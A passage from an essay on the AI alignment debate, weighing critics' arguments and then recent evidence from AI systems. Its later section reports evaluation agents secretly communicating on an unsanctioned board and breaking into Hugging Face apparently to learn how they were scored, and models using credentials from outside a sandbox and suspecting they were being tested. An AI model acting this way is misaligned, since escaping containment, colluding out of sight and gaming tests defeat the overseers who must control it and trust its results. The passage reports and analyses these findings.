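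The growth is a bigger problem for critics who still rely on headcounts. A critic who treated the field's small size in 2011 as evidence against it must now treat its larger size as evidence in its favour, or explain what has changed. If the critic attributes the growth to money and publicity, they must also consider whether a lack of both had kept people out earlier.

What the newcomers found is better evidence than how many of them there are. Karnofsky changed his mind because experts finally had a reason to state their objections and he saw no decisive one. As a result, he now needs less proof before he concludes that experts have simply failed to engage with an unusual idea. That seems a reasonable way to choose which ideas to investigate, since asking a few researchers takes little effort and he had waited six years to do much of it. It is a weaker guide to which ideas to believe, because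 it rests mainly on one case, which he admits is "far from" settled.

### Evidence from AI systems

To settle the question, researchers need evidence about what AI systems do. Twenty years ago they could only reason about hypothetical systems, but now they can study real ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

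This is direct evidence for part of what the early alignment researchers claimed. The agents pursued an aim that their developers had not intended, and got around barriers to do so. It also counts against Karnofsky's 2012 suggestion that advanced AI would work like Google Maps by default, since companies have chosen to build systems that act. But the agents were in a test of hacking skill, where breaking into computers was close to the task, and they did not cause a catastrophe. The case doesn't show how a more capable system would behave in ordinary use.

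A second finding bears on whether anyone can fix such behaviour. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a system's actions. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5 had used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The drop suggests that work can reduce at least this kind of misbehaviour. However, the newer model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

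A sceptic and MIRI's staff can both accept these two findings. The sceptic may still expect ordinary testing to catch such faults while they are minor, while MIRI's staff may expect the tests to stop working as systems get better at recognizing when they are being tested. The two sides therefore disagree about whether systems that behave well in tests will also behave well in real use, which researchers can check as more capable models appear.
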